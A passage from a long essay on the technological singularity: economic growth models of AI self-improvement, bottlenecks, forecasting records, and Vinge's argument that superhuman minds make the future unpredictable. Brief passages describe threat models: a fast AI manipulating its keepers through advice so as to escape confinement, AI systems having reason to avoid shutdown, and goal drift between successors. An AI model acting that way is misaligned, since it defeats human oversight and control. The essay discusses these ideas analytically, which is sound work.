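The equation for *C* is the growth law again, so *C* becomes infinite at a finite date if ω is above 0. *F* is the capital and labour that go into improving physical tasks, and γ sets how much improvements in AI help. The three economists write that *P* explodes too if γ is above 0, but the size of γ matters. Suppose *C* starts at 1, *F* stays at 1 and ω is 1, so *C* becomes infinite after one unit of time. *P* becomes infinite at the same moment if γ is 1, but has gained only 2 units by then if γ is ½. AI could therefore reach its own limits before physical technology had changed much. The equation for *P* also assumes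 that enough intelligence can overcome every physical constraint, which the economists question.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI would probably first speed up the technologies it runs on. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. The table gives their rough estimates for each loop.

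| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for post-training | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

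They expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data they need to automate it. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists at other companies pass on to their apprentices, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

The loop with the longest delays is also the most likely to make progress accelerate. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and if the robots also improve robot technology at all, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, although in the past new techniques have more than made up for scarcity. Leaving aside regulation and war, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 90 percent if all three loops are running.

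An explosion in software could happen without changing the rest of industry. An explosion that depended on chip production would require AI and robots to take over mining, transport and construction as well, and would probably be much slower. A hundred-thousandfold increase is about 16.6 doublings, which would take 33 years at one doubling every two years.

The gap between the two breaks is widest in a scenario that Forethought calls bumpy. Software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in a rapid burst, but then its improvement slows, and AI progress speeds up again only when the slower industrial feedback loops take effect. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster. The gradual scenario has no burst, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024.

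### When research fields speed each other up

Two feedback loops can together make progress accelerate even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose a 10 percent gain in software leads to enough extra research for a further 8 percent gain. On its own, this loop slows down. But suppose the original gain also improves chips by 5 percent, and the better chips lead to another 3 percent gain in software. The original 10 percent gain has now led to a further 11 percent, so progress speeds up.

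*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* extends this reasoning to multiple research sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Davidson, Halperin and their coauthors find that growth becomes super-exponential if the combined effect of these links and the research that higher output pays for outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

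In their simple simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all of the research on software but only 5 percent of it in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The 5 percent has only a modest effect by itself, because under the formula that Kwa applied to code, a sector with 5 percent automation would need a millionfold increase in AI labour to double its research effort. The result therefore depends heavily on full automation of software research and on how far the gains from it continue.

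It also depends on what happens to the other 95 percent of the work. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The main disagreement with economists who expect slow growth is over whether AI will do so.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also models how a need for people, computing power or data can break the feedback loop, and how a richer economy can pay for more computing power and data collection. Money helps less when the constraint is time, as when researchers have to wait years to see whether a treatment works.

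### What stays slow

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites televisions and food, which became cheap as factories and farms improved. Televisions and food cannot replace health care or education, so these industries, where productivity grows slowly, take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

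Aghion and colleagues apply this to AI. Computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. They conclude that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, unlimited output at some tasks still leaves total output finite. Suppose a product requires ten equally important tasks and machines make nine of them instant and free. The formula that Aghion and colleagues use gives these increases in output:

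| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay at the tenth task only | All workers move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| Close to 0 | No increase | 10 times |

In the middle column, 90 percent of the workers have nothing to do. Much of the benefit of automation comes from moving them to the work that machines can't do. But if that work is something like waiting for concrete to set, extra workers don't help, and making 90 percent of the tasks instant achieves very little.

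Under the same formula, automation can continue for decades without growth accelerating. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.2, output grows at about 2.5 percent a year, even as the automated share approaches 100 percent. If machines took over 20 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be about 25 percent, provided that investment in machines kept up. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as whether bottlenecks exist.

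Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic".

They then projected that if AI continues the historical pattern, growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If growth rose steadily to that rate from the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years, the economy would be about six years ahead of its old trend by 2075, too little to count as a discontinuity. In their extreme case, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that people do. The paper is preliminary and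 states that its numbers may change.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that the low elasticity stops mattering once AI can also do the slow tasks, and attributes the disagreement to different expectations of how general AI will become. That seems right. Past machines each did a limited range of jobs, so people could always move to other jobs. An AI that could do any task, with robots for the physical ones, would break that pattern. But the reply depends on AI becoming that general, and the historical data cannot show whether it will.

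### Fields with few experiments and fields with many

The slow tasks differ from one field to another. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof as soon as someone has written it. That helps to explain why AI resolved so many famous open problems there in 2026, while nothing similar has happened in any other science. Research on AI software is slower, because its experiments run on computers but still take chips and time. Developing new chips is slower still, because each new design has to go through a factory.

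Medicine is much further along this scale. Suppose developing a drug takes ten steps over ten years. The first nine are desk and laboratory work that takes three years in total, and the tenth is seven years of trials in patients. If AI makes the first nine steps instant, it removes 90 percent of the steps, but the drug still takes seven years.

AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. If one drug in ten passes its trials and AI raises that to five in ten, the same number of trials produces five times as many drugs. No single drug would reach patients any sooner, so the number of new medicines would stay the same for several years. It would then rise suddenly, perhaps by enough to count as a discontinuity.

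AI can also replace some experiments with predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, while finding them in a laboratory used to take months or years. It learned from a public collection of protein shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring. Few fields have a collection like that, so in most fields someone would have to make the measurements first.

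Some technologies are also close to a physical limit. A gas power station that turns 60 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity cannot double its output per unit of fuel, however well it is designed. AI could still make such a limit irrelevant by improving another technology, such as solar power.

### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that a break was approaching. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year, and expected it only if information could easily replace other inputs, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". If information were replacing other inputs, production should shift towards computers and software, and the shift should be visible in several statistics.

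Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now records similar signs every month. The table compares his results with those in the July 2026 update of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Sign | 2015 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | No | Neutral |
| A growing share of income goes to owners of capital | Yes | Strong evidence |
| The price of capital goods falls ever faster | No | Not tracked |
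| Capital grows faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Yes | One strong and two mild results |
| Wages grow faster | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus also found no sign that consumers were shifting their spending towards industries with fast productivity growth. He extended the two positive trends and found that a singularity was at least about a hundred years away. By 2015 capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take until around 2100 to reach 80 percent, the level at which growth took off in his model.

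Of the 12 indicators that the Stanford lab follows, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong results do not suggest a break in the trend, because both indicators have kept rising at their old rates. The lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a steady rise will eventually count as strong evidence.

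One of Nordhaus's negative results is also weaker than it looks. He expected capital to grow faster than output, but the Stanford lab left that test out because machines that do all the work might eventually produce far more output per unit of capital, so the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that Nordhaus tested one particular model, in which growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The negative results are therefore stronger evidence against that model than against an intelligence explosion.

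The tests would also give little warning of a sudden change, since extending a straight line cannot predict when AI will cross a threshold. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, thought the tests relied on a small amount of fairly recent data. They are much better evidence about the present, because if AI had already broken the trend of technology as a whole, the change should be visible in productivity.

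Some economists think faster AI progress has started to spread to the rest of technology. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the United States entered a "harvest phase" in 2025, when years of investment in AI began to raise productivity. But a July update from the lab he directs found no break in productivity growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, which called slow productivity growth despite rapid advances in computing one of the "great economic mysteries" of the past decade.

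Less than two weeks after the July update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement is about what more powerful AI could do, so it does not contradict the lab's indicators.

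### Hanson's growth modes and the debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson's history of the economy gives a reason to expect a break would spread. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another transition brought a similar increase, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Two transitions are very little evidence for such a forecast, but they show that growth has sped up enormously before and that the change eventually reached most of the economy.

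In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a small team might find the right design for a self-improving AI, which could then go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours, with little outside help. He pointed out that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet only humans built a civilisation.

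Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, which spread as people copy them and trade with each other. The Industrial Revolution made Britain rich, but other countries soon adopted its methods. He also thought that a capable mind needs a vast amount of detailed knowledge, which no single project could gather. He thought AI would probably speed up the whole economy together.

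Developments since then partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Leading AI systems learned from an enormous body of human writing, as Hanson's argument suggests, and they require chips that no small team could afford. But a fairly simple and general design works for a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither point shows what would happen once AI did all the research on its own software.

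The answer may depend on which feedback loops an explosion needs. Forethought argues that if software alone is enough, the company with the most chips and the best algorithms could pull far ahead. If better chips are also needed, the explosion would also depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs new factories, it would involve more countries, and the leader would have to trade with them, much as Hanson described.

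### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products, and argue that faster invention does not automatically speed up the other two. They compare AI mainly to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and trained people to work in new ways.

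They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, can expand only as fast as their cars build up a safety record on real roads. Figures on AI use at work fit their account. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in only 5.7 percent of American working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024.

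The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers to approve it. Low average use is also weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use AI for their own research long before hospitals or factories adopt it. The historical comparison is weaker for an AI that can do the adapting itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, and a sufficiently capable AI might do that kind of work itself.

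Later in 2025, members of both groups agreed in a joint essay that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that an AI this capable would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed, mainly about whether and how soon such an AI would exist. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect today's kind of AI to change most industries gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of an AI that can do the slow tasks too.

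## The argument that the future would become unpredictable

The event horizon school, one of the three schools of thought about the singularity, holds that people could not know what to expect. This is a separate claim from saying that technology would transform the whole economy, since that could happen roughly as people expected. Vinge's argument for the event horizon view does not depend on growth curves, so it could be right even if progress never sped up.

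### Vinge's argument as premises

Vinge did not set the argument out formally, but his 1993 essay contains these steps:

1. Minds more intelligent than any human will come to drive events.
2. To foresee what a mind will choose, a person has to be at least as intelligent as that mind.
3. So people cannot foresee events once such minds exist.

Vinge's idea came from writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, reprints his account of trying to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot give a character better ideas than the author can think of. By 1993, Vinge believed that other science fiction writers had run into the same problem and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions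 of years ahead, but now they found that the unknowable began in the near future.

Vinge supported the first premise by arguing that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. But greater intelligence does not by itself give AI systems control over events. Chess programs, for example, have long been better than every human player without running anything outside chess. AI systems would drive events only if people handed decisions to them or lost control of them, and even then slow factories and drug trials would delay their plans. The premise is therefore a matter of degree, because the future depends more on AI systems' choices as they make more of the decisions.

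The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of the second premise. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

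This proof rules out only predicting every decision without help. Some decisions could still be predicted, since even a beginner can foresee that a champion will recapture after losing a queen. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point about chess but limits it to prediction "without machine aid". A spectator with a chess program on a phone can guess many of a champion's moves without being able to play nearly as well. This kind of help would be least useful for predicting the most capable AI system, because no other machine would match it. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people could still predict such a system better than chance.

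He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which shows that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. But the theorem applies to programs of all kinds, including unintelligent ones, so it gives no reason to expect a change in predictability when AI systems become more intelligent than people.

### Faster minds and better minds

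Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to be superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" means a humanlike mind that runs faster than a human one. If it ran a million times faster, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Vinge thought people could not keep such a mind confined, because it would have years of its own time to think of helpful advice that would also set it free.

The second premise is weak for a mind of this kind. It has no thoughts that a person could not have, so someone with enough time could work out what it would choose. But a prediction that takes a year to make would come too late for an event that happens in half a minute, although it might still be useful for a plan that takes ten years to carry out.

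"Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. In the same way, a person with unlimited time might never think of a strongly superhuman mind's plan. He expected such minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought most speculation about superintelligence wrongly assumed the weak kind.

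The comparison with dogs may exaggerate the gap, because people can sometimes understand an idea that they could not have found. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, mathematicians might be able to understand the proof even if none of them could have written it. The second premise is only about whether people can foresee an idea, which is different from whether they can understand it afterwards.

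### What a weak chess player can predict

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, but he also used chess to explain why he rejects it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to predict the next move can only guess the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for either player, but they can still confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

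*Vingean uncertainty* extends the example with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a weak player thinks each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves is equally likely, and RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with those same probabilities. The weak player then assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than it looks, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. If a game lasts 40 moves with 20 options each time, the result is nearly certain even though the chance of guessing all of Deep Blue's moves is about one in 10⁵².

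The weak player predicts the result from knowing Deep Blue's goal and that it is good at achieving it, not by adding up predictions of the moves. Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable because a thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees knows what the temperature will be without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is a good reason to doubt the second premise, because it shows that this kind of prediction is ordinary. People can make such predictions about machines much simpler than themselves and about players much better than themselves, and the predictions become more reliable as the player improves. The premise is right that people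 couldn't predict a superhuman mind's actions, but they could still predict the results, at least when they know its goal.

Chess is an easy test, however, because the rules fix the goal and allow only three results, and because there is a clear favourite. If Deep Blue played an equally strong program, a weak player would know that both were trying to win but not which one would. Predicting an outcome from a goal also requires that the goal be possible. When OpenAI tried thousands of open mathematical problems in 2026, everyone knew that the aim was to solve them, but they could not predict from this alone which ones would appear in the October release.

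### When people do not know the goals

If people do not know a superhuman mind's goals, they can predict only that it will probably achieve them, which rules out almost no futures. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom responded to Vinge's essay by suggesting a way to narrow the possibilities. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and its values will determine what the world becomes. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when it is built. Each value would correspond to a future that maximised it, and the world would probably settle into one of these futures.

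This requires that developers can give an AI system the values they intend. But developers do not set a model's weights directly, and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. A goal can also be too vague for anyone to predict much from it, such as Yampolskiy's example, "make the world better", which could describe many different worlds.

Even if we know an AI system's goal, we can also predict little about how the system will reach it. The passenger knows that the car will arrive at the airport, but not whether the driver will run a red light. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, and he thinks that the great majority are unsafe. The method can matter more than the goal to people who might be harmed along the way.

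People could still learn something from what a superhuman mind builds. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. But this method works only once the machine exists, so it is better for understanding superhuman minds than for forecasting what they will do.

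### Popper's older argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that nobody can predict the course of history, for reasons that do not involve superhuman minds. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict this growth because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone in 1957 who knew exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it.

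Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that future knowledge is unpredictable only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then any discovery that someone predicts successfully no longer counts. The article compares the claim to a teacher telling students that they cannot answer questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

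The objection works against Popper's claim to have a purely logical proof. It makes less difference in practice, because discoveries have surprised people so often that they will probably go on doing so. The article also gives a more useful counterexample. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Similarly, someone today can predict, without knowing the methods, that developers will find ways to train models with less computing power. People can often foresee what an invention will do, or how large an improvement will be, before anyone knows how it will work.

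According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state that one thing will happen if another does. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike human society. Popper warned against treating a trend as a law of nature, because a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. World population stopped following von Foerster's curve in this way. Popper's argument does not rule out predictions based on an AI system's goals, because they are conditional. For example, if a system's goal is to win a game and it is much the stronger player, it will win.

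Popper's argument applied equally well in 1757 and 1957. It shows that the future has always been unpredictable where it depends on new discoveries, but not that it will become more so. That would require some change in how people make discoveries.

### What AI that writes its own software would add

The first change would be faster progress, which would reduce how far ahead people can foresee technology. Suppose people can now foresee technology in outline about ten years ahead. If discoveries came ten times as fast, they could foresee only about one year ahead, even though no single discovery would be harder to predict than before.

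AI that writes its own software would also change who makes the discoveries. In 1957 a forecaster could assume that the next generation of scientists would think much like the last. That assumption fails if each AI system designs a successor that thinks differently. Asking the AI system for a forecast would not solve the problem. According to a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, an agent that designs another agent or modifies its own code has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the result will do. The AI system would have the same difficulty predicting a more intelligent successor as people have predicting the AI system. Popper had similarly claimed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could ever predict its own future results.

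A designer can have good reasons to trust a design without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew the moves would be aimed at winning because they had written the code that chose them. Today's developers have weaker grounds for trust than a Gödel machine would have, because they rely on tests instead of proofs.

The more serious problem is that goals could change from one AI system to the next. If each successor has a 99 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original goals survive fifty rounds is only about 60 percent. A forecaster who knew the first system's goals perfectly might therefore be wrong about the fiftieth successor's. This problem, which is absent from Popper's argument, is the strongest reason to think that self-programming AI would make the future less predictable than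 ordinary science does.

### What might stay predictable

The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought that people could still rule out futures that break the laws of physics, even after AI became dominant. Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Physics also limits what superhuman minds can foresee. AI Impacts studied a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position to within less than the size of an atom, so a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce any better than a person could.

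The objection is that today's physics may be wrong or incomplete. People in the tenth century could not have listed what would be possible in the twentieth, and they would have been mistaken about what was impossible. The reply is that some fields are much better understood now. Chemists can be confident that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical means. The larger difficulty is that physical limits leave so much open. Someone who knows that nothing can travel faster than light can still predict very little about the world in 2050.

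Competition might make superhuman minds more predictable. Bostrom expected economics to explain some of their behaviour if there were several independent ones, since each would have reason to avoid waste. In an online discussion of Vinge's ideas, Finney (1998) suggested that Hanson's forecasts based on selection and evolution might hold for superhuman minds. He argued that even if people were like ants compared with such minds, they might still predict some of what the minds do, as ants correctly predict some human behaviour.

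But a single AI system may dominate, as Bostrom himself suspected, and it would face no competitive pressure. Several systems might also merge, as Vinge thought superhuman minds could, or agree not to compete. Even if competition continued and favoured efficient systems, we could not predict from this which of them would win or what they would do afterwards.

Some aims are useful for almost any goal, so people could expect an AI system to have them without knowing its goal. A system whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to win at chess both need electricity and have a reason to avoid being switched off. But a system with a small task, or one whose goals include leaving people in control, might have little use for more power, so Yampolskiy's claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will share such aims is too strong. More capable agents also see more exceptions. Keeping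 the queen helps with nearly every plan in chess, but champions sometimes sacrifice theirs because they see a win that the audience does not. At best, then, forecasters could use these aims to predict what superhuman minds will need, but not what they will do with it.

### Predicting the date

Vinge could give a range of dates for the arrival of superhuman minds because that doesn't require predicting what they will do. Someone could also know what an intelligence explosion would lead to without knowing when it would start or how long it would take.

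Li and colleagues studied how uncertain the date of an "explosion" would be, meaning the moment when capability becomes infinite in the model. The ordinary growth law gives an explosion a single exact date. They replaced its smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and the next is likely to arrive sooner because the AI systems doing the research are better. For illustration, they used Chan and colleagues' values for the returns ratio and the initial doubling time.

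| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Average time to the explosion | 90 percent range | Average time until an observer can detect acceleration | Average time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
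| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 24.9 months | 9 days |

The date of an explosion is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small steps, because the random waits between them average out. If progress consists of a few large steps, the date depends almost entirely on the first few waits. Large steps make the average date later, but they also make a very early explosion more likely. The chance of an explosion within a year is about 20 percent with tenfold steps, compared with 0.7 percent with steps of 10 percent. Nobody knows which step size is closest to real AI research.

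As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time remaining, because after each improvement the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each step doubles capability, the 90 percent range for the remaining time is 2.1 to 7.1 times the expected length of the current doubling, so the top of the range is always more than three times the bottom. The range is about 10 to 32 months when a doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, and about 2 to 7 weeks when it is expected to take a week.

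The last two columns of the table concern an imaginary observer who must tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer needs to see 130 steps of 1 percent, but only nine doublings or five tenfold steps. By the ninth doubling, the explosion is on average only 1.7 months away, so the observer gets little warning despite needing fewer steps.

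Real observers would usually have a harder job than the imaginary one, who sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and how strongly progress would accelerate. People outside an AI company see only test scores and new models, though they may also have evidence that the imaginary observer lacks, such as company announcements.

All these figures assume that forecasters know the returns ratio *r*, which they do not. Li and colleagues calculate what follows from one estimate of *r*, with a 90 percent range from about 0.73 to 2.09. Under that estimate, there is a 74 percent chance that *r* is above 1, which is required for an explosion. If there is an explosion, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The wait is very long when *r* is only slightly above 1. At 1.01, the smooth version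 of the model takes about 54 years. Such cases are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, even though every one of them ends in an explosion.

Better measurements of *r* would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from the random timing of discoveries. The model also leaves out limits on chips and data. If improvements took effect only after a fixed delay, however short, there would be no date to predict.

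### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. Early predictions of human-level machines, including Good's, gave dates that were too early, and Vinge mentioned a complaint that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge's own range, 2005 to 2030, ends in four years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern in which forecasters place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Forecasts that follow this pattern provide little information about when human-level AI will arrive, but the evidence for the pattern comes from a small set of predictions.

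Short-range forecasts, by contrast, have tended to predict too little progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. He asked professional superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how well AI systems would do on two difficult tests, MATH and MMLU. Progress was much faster than they expected. In a later contest for 2023 they again predicted too little progress, and AI experts predicted even less. When FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the best AI score was 2 percent. Within months OpenAI's o3 model had reached 25 percent.

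The clearest recent test concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. OpenAI's AI-generated proof settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

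A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 81 percent | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 30 percent | 0.49 |

The optimists did well by this measure, but even they probably did not expect the result so soon. A forecaster who gave 81 percent, and assumed the same chance in each of the fifteen years to 2040 until it happened, would have put that yearly chance at only about 10 percent. One who gave 30 percent would have put it at about 2 percent.

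One event cannot show which experts are generally better forecasters. The repeated underestimates are more informative, but they are evidence of bias as much as of unpredictability, and forecasters can correct for a known bias. None of these forecasts tests Vinge's claim directly, because they are about how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability, not what happens after those systems surpass people at everything.

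### Which kinds of unpredictability follow

Vinge's argument shows that people could not predict in detail what a much more intelligent mind would do. Together with Popper's argument, it also gives good reason to think that they could not know in advance what the mind would discover. It does not show that they could predict nothing, because they might still know the mind's goals. Whether they would know them depends on how developers build AI systems and how well they can check what those systems are trying to do.

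Vinge eventually settled for a similar claim. In *Singularity*, a message to the discussion that Finney took part in, Vinge (1998) claimed only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in another message headed *Singularity*, wrote that it was hard to object much to that wording, and that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

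The weaker claim fits the image of a horizon less well. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between a mind and the person predicting it. If so, foresight would fade gradually as AI systems improved, and at different times in different fields. People lost the ability to predict a chess computer's moves decades ago, but they can still follow much of what AI systems do in other fields. People would lose foresight suddenly only if AI systems became much more intelligent in a short time, which depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion.

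## What each reading implies for planning

People have to make long-term plans before anyone knows which claims about the singularity are true. Different claims require different plans, because some describe a future that forecasters can predict and others describe one that nobody can.

### Four kinds of plan

On the accelerating change reading, technology follows smooth curves, so a planner should extrapolate them and schedule around them. Sometimes it is best to wait before starting. Suppose a calculation would take ten years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every year. Someone who waits 2.8 years and then buys a computer seven times as fast will finish 4.2 years from now. Even if speed doubles only every two years, someone who waits 2.8 years will finish in 6.6 years. But waiting does not work for tasks that must be finished before a technology arrives, such as writing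 safety rules for it.

If an intelligence explosion is possible, a planner should act early, because later attempts to steer AI may fail. Ord gives several reasons. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the development of powerful AI more than the safety research and public debate that must keep pace with it. A single AI system with bad goals could corrupt all of its successors. Bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do. A company a few months ahead of its rivals might also gain a decisive lead. The planner should therefore focus on the starting conditions, such as the first systems' goals and who controls them.

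On the event horizon reading, a planner cannot rank plans by their distant results, so it is sensible to keep options open and favour plans that work tolerably well in many futures.

Those who see AI as a normal technology would adapt to problems as they appear. In a 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that even full automation of the tasks in most office jobs would not cause a discontinuity, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers.

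| Reading | Main advice | Cost if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Extrapolate and schedule | Plans come too late if progress leaves the curve |
| Intelligence explosion | Shape the starting conditions now | People lose benefits and fix rules too early |
| Event horizon | Keep options open | People pay for flexibility they never use |
| Normal technology | Adapt as problems appear | Problems arrive faster than people can adapt |

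### Whether unpredictability makes planning pointless

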